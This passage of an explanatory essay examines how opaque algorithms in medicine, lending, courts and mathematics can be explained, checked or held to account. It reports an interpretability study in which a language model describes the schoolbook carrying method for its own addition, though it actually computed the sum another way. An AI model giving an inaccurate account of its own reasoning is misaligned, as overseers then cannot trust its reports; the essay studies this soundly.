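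People's reports of their own reasons are also unreliable. In one study, shoppers denied that a stocking's position had influenced them, although it had. A mismatch between stated and real reasons therefore does not in itself make language models worse than experts.

### Tracing the computation itself

Researchers can also ignore what the model writes and study the numbers inside it as it runs, which they cannot do with a judge. These numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku using parts that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the word "capital". They then diagrammed how these parts influence one another as the network produces an answer.

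In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a step for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. To test whether this step affected the answer, they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the output changed to Sacramento. This kind of intervention is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it tests whether the supposed cause produces the effect.

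The same method showed that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of parts estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. It had learned to describe addition from the way people write about arithmetic, separately from learning to add.

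The researchers also traced how the model handled a medical case about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested one that fitted pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The diagram contained a step for that disease, although the model had not yet named it. When the researchers suppressed this step, the model suggested a different symptom. This would help a doctor see which diagnosis the advice was based on.

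But the diagrams describe the imitation network, which reproduces the original only in part, so they omit any mechanism in the original that the imitation fails to copy. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of tens of words, while a patient's notes or a bail file can run to thousands.

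## What explanations are used for, and what can replace them

Whether it is worth hours of work to explain a model's output depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital may need to find out where its model goes wrong, and researchers may want to learn something about a disease. A woman refused a loan needs to know what she can do about it and whether the bank treats similar applicants the same way. People also use explanations to keep self-interested officials in check, and many see giving them as a matter of respect. But finding errors, learning, getting a decision changed and treating similar cases the same way are practical tasks, and something other than an explanation might do them as well.

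### Finding errors before they do harm

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in the United States in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could follow. On one dataset they scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a less accurate method that produced readable if–then rules had linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying.

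Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they died less often than other patients. The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death therefore matched the records, but it would have been unsafe to send patients home because of it.

Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not have revealed this. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. The patients set aside for testing also went to intensive care, so 5% of them died. A model that forecasts 5% then has an average squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and a model that forecasts 20% has an error of 0.0475 + 0.15² = 0.07. The test therefore favours the 5% model, which would lead the hospital to send these patients home. Once the hospital did so, the 5% model's error would rise to 0.1825 and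 the 20% model's to 0.16. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would only have increased confidence in the wrong model.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also linked asthma to low risk, because they could fix this by changing one number.

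They might have learned a good deal without a readable model. Anyone who can run an opaque model can enter the same patient with and without asthma and compare the two predictions. One of the study's datasets, which Caruana and colleagues reused in 2015, had 46 facts about each patient, so testing each fact would take 46 comparisons and testing each pair would take 1,035, which a computer could run quickly. But in an opaque model the effect of asthma may depend on many other facts, so a comparison for one patient may not hold for the next. In an additive model, each term works the same way for every patient, so a doctor needs to inspect it only once.

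That dataset covered 14,199 patients. A readable additive model with terms for some pairs of facts scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) or an opaque method called random forests (0.846). The additive model showed the asthma pattern again, and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, which the earlier study had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but the model could not confirm it. Someone with medical knowledge still had to decide which patterns were misleading, and that person can be wrong. Some of the signs the newborn-unit nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who knew only adult medicine might have deleted them from a model.

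Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Finding this kind of error requires comparing what the model learned with how it will be used, because accuracy scores contain no information about the intended use.

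### Learning why an answer works

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for what people accumulate when they accept answers that work without finding out why. He borrowed the idea from software, where a programmer's shortcut may lead to extra repairs later. Medicine has long had such debts. Zittrain notes that the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. In an essay that The Living Library reposted, he adds that chemists discovered aspirin in 1897 but nobody convincingly explained how it worked until 1995.

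People with headaches were better off taking aspirin during those 98 years than waiting for the explanation. An intellectual debt can therefore be worth having as long as the answer keeps working. A theory of why something works also indicates when it will stop working, so not having one becomes a problem when conditions change. If a hospital knows that asthma patients survive because of intensive care, it can foresee what will happen when it withdraws that care, even with no records of patients who went without it.

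Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from Google searches. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search service had increased flu-related searches. The model did not account for why people searched, so it could not distinguish searches by sick people from searches prompted by Google's suggestions.

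Debts can also combine when one system acts on another's output. Zittrain's essay describes an out-of-print book about flies that was listed on Amazon for $1.7 million in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, while the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Both rules were simple and made some commercial sense, but together they raised the prices by about 27% a round, enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in 41 rounds. Explaining either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

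Frequent measurement can make up for a missing theory if conditions change slowly enough. American health officials counted doctor visits for flu-like illness every week, so researchers could show that Google's estimates were wrong. Even though those counts were about two weeks old, a simple projection from them predicted better than Google's model. But measurement can reveal a failure only after it has begun, and it can't help people choose between options that nobody has tried.

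### What a refused applicant needs

A bank may refuse an applicant because its records about her are false, or because they are true and her case is weak. She needs different things in each situation.

If an applicant's records are false, she needs to see them and have someone correct them. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with help from the researchers. For about 5% of them, correcting the errors moved their credit score into a better risk category. None of them needed to know how the score worked. If another woman's debt is listed in an applicant's file by mistake, an applicant who can see the whole file can point it out, and the bank can delete it and run the model again.

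Access to the file is therefore a good substitute for an explanation when the file is short and she can recognise its entries, but a poorer one when the bank uses hundreds of entries or buys an estimate of her "financial stability" from another company. She cannot tell whether such an estimate is wrong unless someone explains what it is based on, and she may not have time to check all the other entries. A list of the entries that mattered most would help her decide which to check first, though she should still be able to challenge the others.

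If the records are accurate, she needs to know what she could change. A counterfactual explanation, found by searching for a similar case that the model would approve, can give her a target, such as an income $10,000 higher. But by the time she reaches it, the bank may have replaced the model with one that requires an increase of $12,000. To plan, she also needs a commitment, such as a promise from the bank to approve her if she reaches the target within a year and nothing else in her file gets worse.

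Banks have a reason to be careful about telling applicants what would improve their scores. Suppose people who fill in the form in the morning repay more often, so the model favours them. If the bank told applicants this, they would all apply in the morning, and the time of day would no longer predict repayment. Telling them that a higher income improves the score doesn't cause this problem, because a higher income also makes repayment easier. If a bank can't tell an applicant what to change without ruining its model, the model probably relies on facts that have little to do with her ability to repay.

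A good audit of the bank's decisions can't replace any of this. If the bank is right about 98% of applicants, the public has reason to trust it in general, but the woman with someone else's debt in her file still has no loan.

### A stated reason as a commitment

Giving a reason also affects later decisions. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it is also making a commitment about other cases. Suppose a judge jails the 23-year-old man "because he missed a court date last year". That reason applies to every defendant who did the same. If she wants to release the next one, she has to point to a relevant difference or admit that the reason was not enough to justify jail.

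Schauer did not think such commitments are absolute. He also saw a drawback in them, because a judge who states a broad reason commits herself in cases she has not yet considered. This helps explain why courts sometimes rule without giving reasons.

The commitment can work even if the stated reason is not what moved her. If she really jailed the man for slouching but cited the missed date, lawyers can still hold her to the cited reason next time. People's poor knowledge of their own motives therefore matters less here than when their reasons are used as explanations. But someone has to compare her decisions, and a judge with a long list of possible reasons can nearly always find a difference between the cases.

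A fixed algorithmic rule is consistent in one sense, because it always gives the same output for the same recorded facts. The Texas magistrates were much less consistent by this standard, since models of two of them gave different results for nearly every young defendant. But no two people have the same file, so someone has to decide which differences matter. In a points score, that decision is visible. An opaque model may refuse an applicant with an income of $40,000 and approve one with $40,100, even though nobody has committed to a principle that makes the $100 matter.

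Testers can partly make up for this by giving the model pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a name or the date of the application. This is a stronger check than a lawyer can make on a judge, who can't decide the same case twice without remembering it. But the result holds only for the version tested. A bank that retrains its model every month may treat identical applicants differently in March and April, and a language model may answer differently on two runs because its choice of words is usually partly random. A reason the bank has published still applies after it changes its software.

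### Medicines that nobody can explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argued influentially for relying on tests instead of explanations. Besides aspirin, he cites lithium, which doctors have prescribed for bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a treatment may fail despite a convincing theory or work well without one. In his view, doctors are justified in using a treatment if there is good evidence that it benefits patients. He concludes that hospitals should hold models to the same standard, and that preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one could harm patients.

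Heart medicine offers a strong example of the danger he has in mind. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. The explanation for this treatment was easy to follow and fitted what doctors knew. Then, in 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported a randomised trial that compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

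The trial could show this without anyone knowing why the drugs were harmful. When researchers assign a drug at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has measured. A large difference in deaths is then good evidence that the drug caused it. Hospitals can test a model the same way, by choosing at random the patients whose doctors will use it, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

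Critics reply that a trial supports a fixed treatment in a defined population. A tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, but a retrained model is a different model. Even an unchanged model can receive different data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero because staff entered zero when they did not measure it or thought it normal, so the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. If the hospital installed a system that recorded the actual figure, the model would start to receive values such as 80 that were absent from its training data. More complete records could therefore make a tested model unreliable, which doctors would not expect.

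Drugs and models differ in degree. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and doctors prescribe drugs to kinds of patients who were not in the trials. A hospital can also forbid changes to a model until someone has tested the new version. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that lets manufacturers of medical AI get advance approval for specified changes if they also specify how they will test them. The reply therefore does not defeat London's argument, but evidence from a trial of a model may go out of date faster than evidence about a drug. London wants hospitals to restrict a model to the tasks for which they have evidence.

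A trial's overall result can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model that makes the asthma mistake. Asthma patients are 5% of the total, and their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. Among everyone else, the model lowers the death rate by one percentage point. The overall death rate changes by 0.05 × 15 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.2 percentage points, so the model saves lives on average. The researchers could count asthma patients separately, but only if they thought to do so and had enough of them. If a trial includes 30 pregnant women and none of them dies, their true death rate could still be as high as about 10%.

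The comparison with medicine also sets a standard that many models have not met, because accuracy on old records is not equivalent to success in a trial. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care just to collect better training data is usually unethical, so models have to learn from the care that patients happened to receive. Testing a finished model in a trial is easier to defend, provided that doctors are really unsure whether it helps. Once doctors had read the asthma rule, they were no longer unsure, and a trial that sent asthma patients home would have been indefensible.

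### Watching the results after release

An outcome audit compares a model's past predictions with what happened, usually group by group. Monitoring repeats the comparison while the model is in use and can detect changes since the trial. Neither requires access to the model's calculations. The audit of the health-cost algorithm succeeded because the researchers had a measure of illness as well as the predicted costs. Comparing the pneumonia model's forecast deaths with actual deaths would have revealed nothing wrong until hospitals began to act on the forecasts.

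By then, the evidence of the fault would have been patients' deaths. Suppose a hospital sees ten asthma patients with pneumonia a month and sends them all home, expecting 5% to die, which is one or two deaths in three months. If the true rate is 20%, about six will die in that time. That is enough to raise an alarm, but four or five of those patients would have lived if someone had found the fault in advance.

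Acting on a prediction can also make it hard to tell whether the prediction was right. If a model warns that a patient will develop sepsis, and he stays well after doctors give him antibiotics, the records look the same as if the warning had been false. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may rate such patients as safe, which repeats the asthma mistake. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what doctors did because of the warning, and may need to withhold some low-level warnings at random to see what happens without them.

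### Checking the answer instead of the method

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, an opaque model or a lucky guess.

In mathematics, a computer check can replace an explanation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. If the proof passes the check and the theorem stated in Lean is the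 one mathematicians care about, they can accept it even if they can't follow the proof and don't know how the model found it.

The release also showed what happens without the check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later, because a sign error in one invalidated the two that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about serious errors in the rest. Where there is no Lean proof, mathematicians have to check the argument by reading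 it, and some manuscripts are very hard to read. One mathematician who tried to read the paper on a favourite problem said that a journal editor would have put it "straight into the bin", as a colleague recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

A successful check applies only to what is written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the statement that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. This is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 when $x$ is 0, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model wrote a correct proof instead, which passed the check. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the false argument was sound.

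Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the Lean version uses a different method and proves a weaker intermediate result than the paper claims. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the Lean check can establish the theorem while leaving the written explanation in doubt.

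Checking a proof also doesn't remove the intellectual debt. Mathematicians read proofs partly to find methods they can use elsewhere, and a certificate of correctness doesn't provide any. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. This objection matters to anyone who wants to prove further theorems, though someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can ignore it.

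Few decisions about people allow such a check. A pathologist can confirm a diagnosis of cancer from a tissue sample, whichever model or doctor suggested it. But a court has no proof to inspect for a forecast that a defendant has a 40% risk of offending, and even his later behaviour cannot show that the figure was right for him.

### When the substitutes are enough

When nobody can check an answer directly, people can count errors instead of understanding them if they see outcomes quickly, have many similar cases and can reverse mistakes. A company that blocks card payments it suspects of fraud meets these conditions. A customer whose payment fails usually complains within minutes, the company handles millions of payments, and it can unblock a card the same day. It can therefore rely on an opaque model as long as it answers complaints, tracks the error rate for different groups of customers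 and lets some suspicious payments through to see whether they are fraudulent.

The number of cases determines how soon anyone will notice a fault. Suppose a model's error rate in some group has risen from 5% to 10%. An auditor needs about 150 cases from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The card company may see that many in a minute. A clinic that treats ten patients a year with a rare disease would need 15 years, and by then the model and the treatment would have changed. The clinic therefore has more reason to want a model that its doctors can read, or to pool its results with other clinics.

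It is sometimes worth paying to observe outcomes that would otherwise stay unknown. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can find out by lending small sums to a random sample of them. It can calculate the cost in advance and bear it itself. A court could learn just as much by releasing a random sample of the defendants it would otherwise jail, but the harm would fall on the victims of any crimes they committed. Courts can learn something with less harm by comparing lenient and strict judges, as the bail studies did, provided that judges still make enough of the decisions themselves.

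Pneumonia is common, and hospitals find out within weeks whether a patient has survived. A hospital using the neural network would probably have noticed eventually that too many asthma patients were dying at home. The researchers found the problem before any patient had died because of it, since another method produced rules that people could read.

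## Who answers for an unexplained decision

Suppose a hospital had used the neural network after all and sent a man with asthma home because of its prediction, and he had died. His widow asks who is responsible. The doctor followed a tool the hospital had told her to use, and the hospital had chosen it because it did well in tests. The builders had trained it on accurate records, and none of them had written a rule about asthma. The doctor, the hospital and the builders could all truthfully say they hadn't known about the fault.

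In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens writes that holding someone to account requires them to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, an inspector or a professional board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may then face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the person would only be supplying information.

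### Where the sequence breaks down

An expert who can't fully explain a judgement can still give a partial account of it. A doctor can say what she examined, which diseases she considered and why she didn't order another scan, and others can check her account against her notes from the day. If she relied on an opaque model, she can report the data she entered and the number it returned, but she can't explain why it produced that number, and the company that built it may not be able to either.

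Other doctors can question a doctor about her decision, and a malpractice court can decide whether a competent doctor could have reached the same conclusion, even if nobody knows what really led her to it. In some ways a model is easier to examine, since an investigator can change one fact and run the case again. But the investigator needs the version in use on the day of the decision, and the company may refuse access or may have replaced that version. There is also no established standard for what output a competent model would have given for the patient.

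A board can take away a doctor's licence, and a higher court can release someone a judge wrongly jailed. A hospital can withdraw or correct a faulty model, which protects later patients but does not punish the model. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which person or organisation will answer for the model's errors.

Experts often escape accountability too, as bail judges can when they jail someone who poses no danger. But there are already hearing records, appeal courts and rules about written reasons for judges. Someone has to create the equivalents for a model by storing old versions, recording every output and naming an official who can change the result.

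An institution can also publish a careful account of an algorithm that doesn't help the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor-visa applications by risk, and has published an official assessment of it. Staff answer a questionnaire, and the weighted answers place the system in one of four impact levels. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared this assessment with discussions on Reddit, where applicants were still trying to work out the criteria by comparing their results. People who post about their visas may be more frustrated than most applicants. But the assessment covered the system as a whole, so it could inform auditors but could not tell any applicant why an officer had refused their application.

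### Whether anyone is to blame

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a learning machine can do harm for which nobody is to blame. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have known how it would behave and had control over it. If a lift falls because of a weak cable, they blame the maker, and if it falls because an operator overloaded it, they blame the operator. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do something that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted, and Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either one.

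His argument covers fewer tools than it may seem to. A bail score or a pneumonia model usually stays the same until somebody retrains it, so its makers can test the version that people will use. They may not foresee a particular fault, such as the link between asthma and low risk. But researchers found that link in the 1990s, so anyone who now builds a medical model from hospital records has reason to look for similar patterns. A court can blame builders who don't look. The gap then includes only the faults that careful testing would have missed.

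Even for those faults, the law can make an institution pay without finding anyone to blame. Employers already pay for their employees' carelessness, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took care. Bovens describes a "corporate" form of accountability in which the forum treats the whole organisation as one actor, so it doesn't have to work out what each employee contributed.

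Courts can apply this to software without new legal theories. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. In 2024 the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. Montgomery (2026) recounts in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible.

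An injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective, and opacity can still prevent her from doing so. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, the court has to presume one unless the maker proves otherwise. The maker then bears the risk of selling a product that nobody can inspect. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

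Liability also doesn't prevent an organisation from passing the blame down to its staff. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, and so protecting the system's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

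A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone, that Uber had supervised its operators badly, and that it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, so she was not just a scapegoat. But Uber had made her attention the main safeguard, and people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that rarely requires intervention.

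In other cases, a recommendation can protect the person who follows it, as the legislature's recommendation may have protected Kentucky's judges. Montgomery argues that institutions can say the system acted by itself when that suits them, and say that an employee approved the result if the first explanation becomes awkward. One way to test the second explanation is to ask whether the employee had enough time and information to reject the result, and whether the institution would have let her.

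### When secrecy suits the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers often benefit from opacity. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests and knows more about what it is doing, as when a mechanic recommends repairs to a car owner. Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies as agents of the public. They extend this to banks and employers where laws, such as those against discrimination, limit how these organisations may use their power over people.

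An agent can neglect its duties when it designs the tool. It may use a convenient proxy because its errors will harm the people it misjudges, not the agent, or it may work hard to avoid the errors that others will notice and ignore the rest. Once the tool is in use, the agent has a motive to keep these choices secret. It can't admit that motive, so it needs a respectable reason for the secrecy.

One such reason is that people would game the system by making themselves look more deserving than they are. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this requires four conditions: the proxy is only loosely related to what it is meant to measure, people can change the published facts, changing them takes little effort or money, and the change doesn't make anyone more deserving. A defendant can't game his age or his past convictions, for example, because he can't change them. They also imagine a charity that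 wants employees with a real commitment to community service. If it hires anyone who has volunteered for ten hours, people without that commitment will volunteer for a weekend to get the job, but hardly any of them would volunteer ten hours a week for five years if the charity required that instead. An organisation that fears gaming can therefore often prevent it by choosing a better proxy.

The other common reason is trade secrecy. A company may not invest in a better model if competitors can copy it at once. But if a government has paid a company to build a tool, the price already covers the work. Secrecy may also last longer for these tools than for most products, because a decision tool usually stays inside the organisation that uses it, where competitors can't take it apart as they could a machine they had bought.

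Cofone and Strandburg would start with errors to find out when an organisation is using secrecy to hide something. An organisation can publish its model's errors without revealing how the model works. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and wrongly approves 20 of every 1,000 who would have defaulted. The bank loses money on the bad loans, while the applicants bear much of the harm from the wrongful refusals. The imbalance may be reasonable, since one default can wipe out the profit on many good loans, or it may show that the bank didn't care about the applicants it wrongly refused. Under their proposal, the bank would have to justify the imbalance or disclose more.

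The presumption in favour of disclosure would be stronger if error rates differed greatly between two groups. It would also be stronger if both errors were common in every group, because a tool that performs so badly contains little worth copying. The bank could first disclose where its data came from and what outcome the model predicts. If that didn't settle the matter, it could show the code to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court that orders the parties to keep it confidential. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that auditors have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the bank may want to be hired again.

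The proposal is practical, but wrongful refusals are hard to count because nobody sees what those refused would have done. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an organisation with no estimate of its errors already fails a minimum standard, and that a duty to publish estimates would lead organisations to collect the data. Collecting it is easier for a bank, which can experiment with small loans, than for a court.

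Error rates can also differ without any misconduct, since even a well-calibrated model usually produces different error rates when two groups default at different rates. A gap therefore justifies asking questions but doesn't prove misconduct. Cofone and Strandburg do allow decision-makers to rebut the presumption.

### What a regulator should ask to see

A regulator could avoid much of this by allowing only models it can read. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse when this is a good idea. In their mathematical model, a lender builds a credit score and a regulator with somewhat different aims oversees it. The regulator can require a simple score it fully understands. Alternatively, it can allow a complex score, ask for a short summary of how the score treats a few facts, and order the lender to change the score based on what the summary reveals.

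One of their examples involves a home-equity line, which lets people borrow against the value of their house. People with such a line may be safer than other borrowers in good years but riskier in a recession. The lender cares about risk in the average year, while the regulator cares about risk in a recession. Suppose four years in five are good. Among people with no past default, those without a line have a 10% risk of default in a good year and 15% in a recession, while those with a line have a 5% risk in a good year and 25% in a recession. A past default adds ten percentage points in any year. Half of the people with a past default have a line, as do half of those without one.

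The bank's forecasts average over good and bad years, so someone with a line and no past default gets a forecast of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. The table compares these forecasts with the risks in a recession and with what the bank would forecast after each of two audits.

| Applicant | Bank's forecast | Risk in a recession | After an audit of past defaults | After an audit of home-equity lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
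| No past default, no line | 11% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| No past default, has a line | 9% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Past default, no line | 21% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Past default, has a line | 19% | 35% | 29% | 35% |

If the regulator asks how the score treats past defaults, it learns that the average forecast is 10% for people without a past default and 20% for people with one. In a recession these averages should be 20% and 30%, so the regulator orders the bank to add ten percentage points to every forecast. The bank obeys, but continues to rate people with a credit line as safer. If the bank refuses everyone whose forecast is above 20%, it will now approve people whose recession risk is 25% and refuse people whose risk is 15%.

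If the regulator asks about home-equity lines instead, it learns that the average forecast is 14% for people with a line and 16% for people without. In a recession these should be 30% and 20%. It orders the bank to add 16 points for people with a line and four for the others, and all four forecasts then match the recession risks. (The match is exact because a past default adds the same ten points for everyone. With real data it would be approximate.)

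Now suppose the regulator required a score simple enough to use only one fact. Whichever fact the bank chose, its safer group would contain people with a 15% risk and people with a 25% risk, and the bank would have to treat them alike. The two facts in this example stand in for the hundreds that a real score may use.

Blattner and colleagues also tested the idea on American credit records, training boosted trees on over 200,000 borrowers with more than 500 facts about each. Without restrictions from the regulator, a lender using this model would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. When the regulator could restrict a general summary of the model, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the summary focused on facts related to the difference between the groups, the gap fell almost to zero, and the model still predicted risk well. A simple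 formula using a few facts predicted risk considerably worse and narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point.

The comparison is less favourable to complex models than it looks, because the simple formula was a linear regression on a few facts, and some readable models are much more accurate. In Blattner and colleagues' theory, full transparency is better when a simple model loses little accuracy or when the regulator and the lender want very different things. They also assume in their main analysis that the regulator knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does, but a real regulator might not know to ask about home-equity lines.

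The two proposals fit together fairly well, since a regulator could use differences in error rates to decide what to ask about. The regulator would get answers about the bank from the audits, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know why the bank had refused her.

### Six disputes

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited risk scores produced by COMPAS, an algorithm whose method is secret. The court reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers on his questionnaire, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. It ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, and that reports giving scores to judges must carry warnings, for instance that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned how it treats minority offenders. A judge who reads these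 warnings has reason to be careful but still can't tell whether a particular score is too high.

A federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously a year later. Houston's school district rated teachers with a secret formula from the software company SAS that compared their pupils' test results with predicted ones. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores, but they couldn't recalculate the scores and the district didn't check them. The district admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because that would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores. The court let SAS keep the formula secret but held that a jury could find the procedure unfair to the teachers. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't check.

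The Houston formula was about as secret as COMPAS, but a teacher could lose her job because of her score. The Wisconsin judge, by contrast, had his own reasons for his decision, and a higher court could review them. The teachers' ruling also suggests that a company may keep its method a trade secret, but that a public body may then have to stop using the results against people.

South Africa used a simple rule to check applicants for a welfare grant, but they had little chance to correct its results. The government introduced the grant in 2020 for people with no income, and by 2022 it was checking bank accounts and official databases automatically. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. The databases were out of date, and people could appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from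 16 million to 5.6 million. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal. The rule about deposits was easy to understand, but applicants still needed an official who would look at a bank statement and accept that the money was a loan.

The dispute over nH Predict is about whether the people who officially made the decisions were free to do so. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used this algorithm to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Families of patients sued that year, alleging that over 90% of appealed refusals were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool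 as a guide and not to decide coverage.

If the families' figures are right, two of every 1,000 refused patients appeal, and the other 998 have to accept a decision nobody has reviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 90%. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

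In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after concluding that no human had reviewed some of its decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that helped with the case, traces the fine to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings, so they lost their income without anyone having looked at their case.

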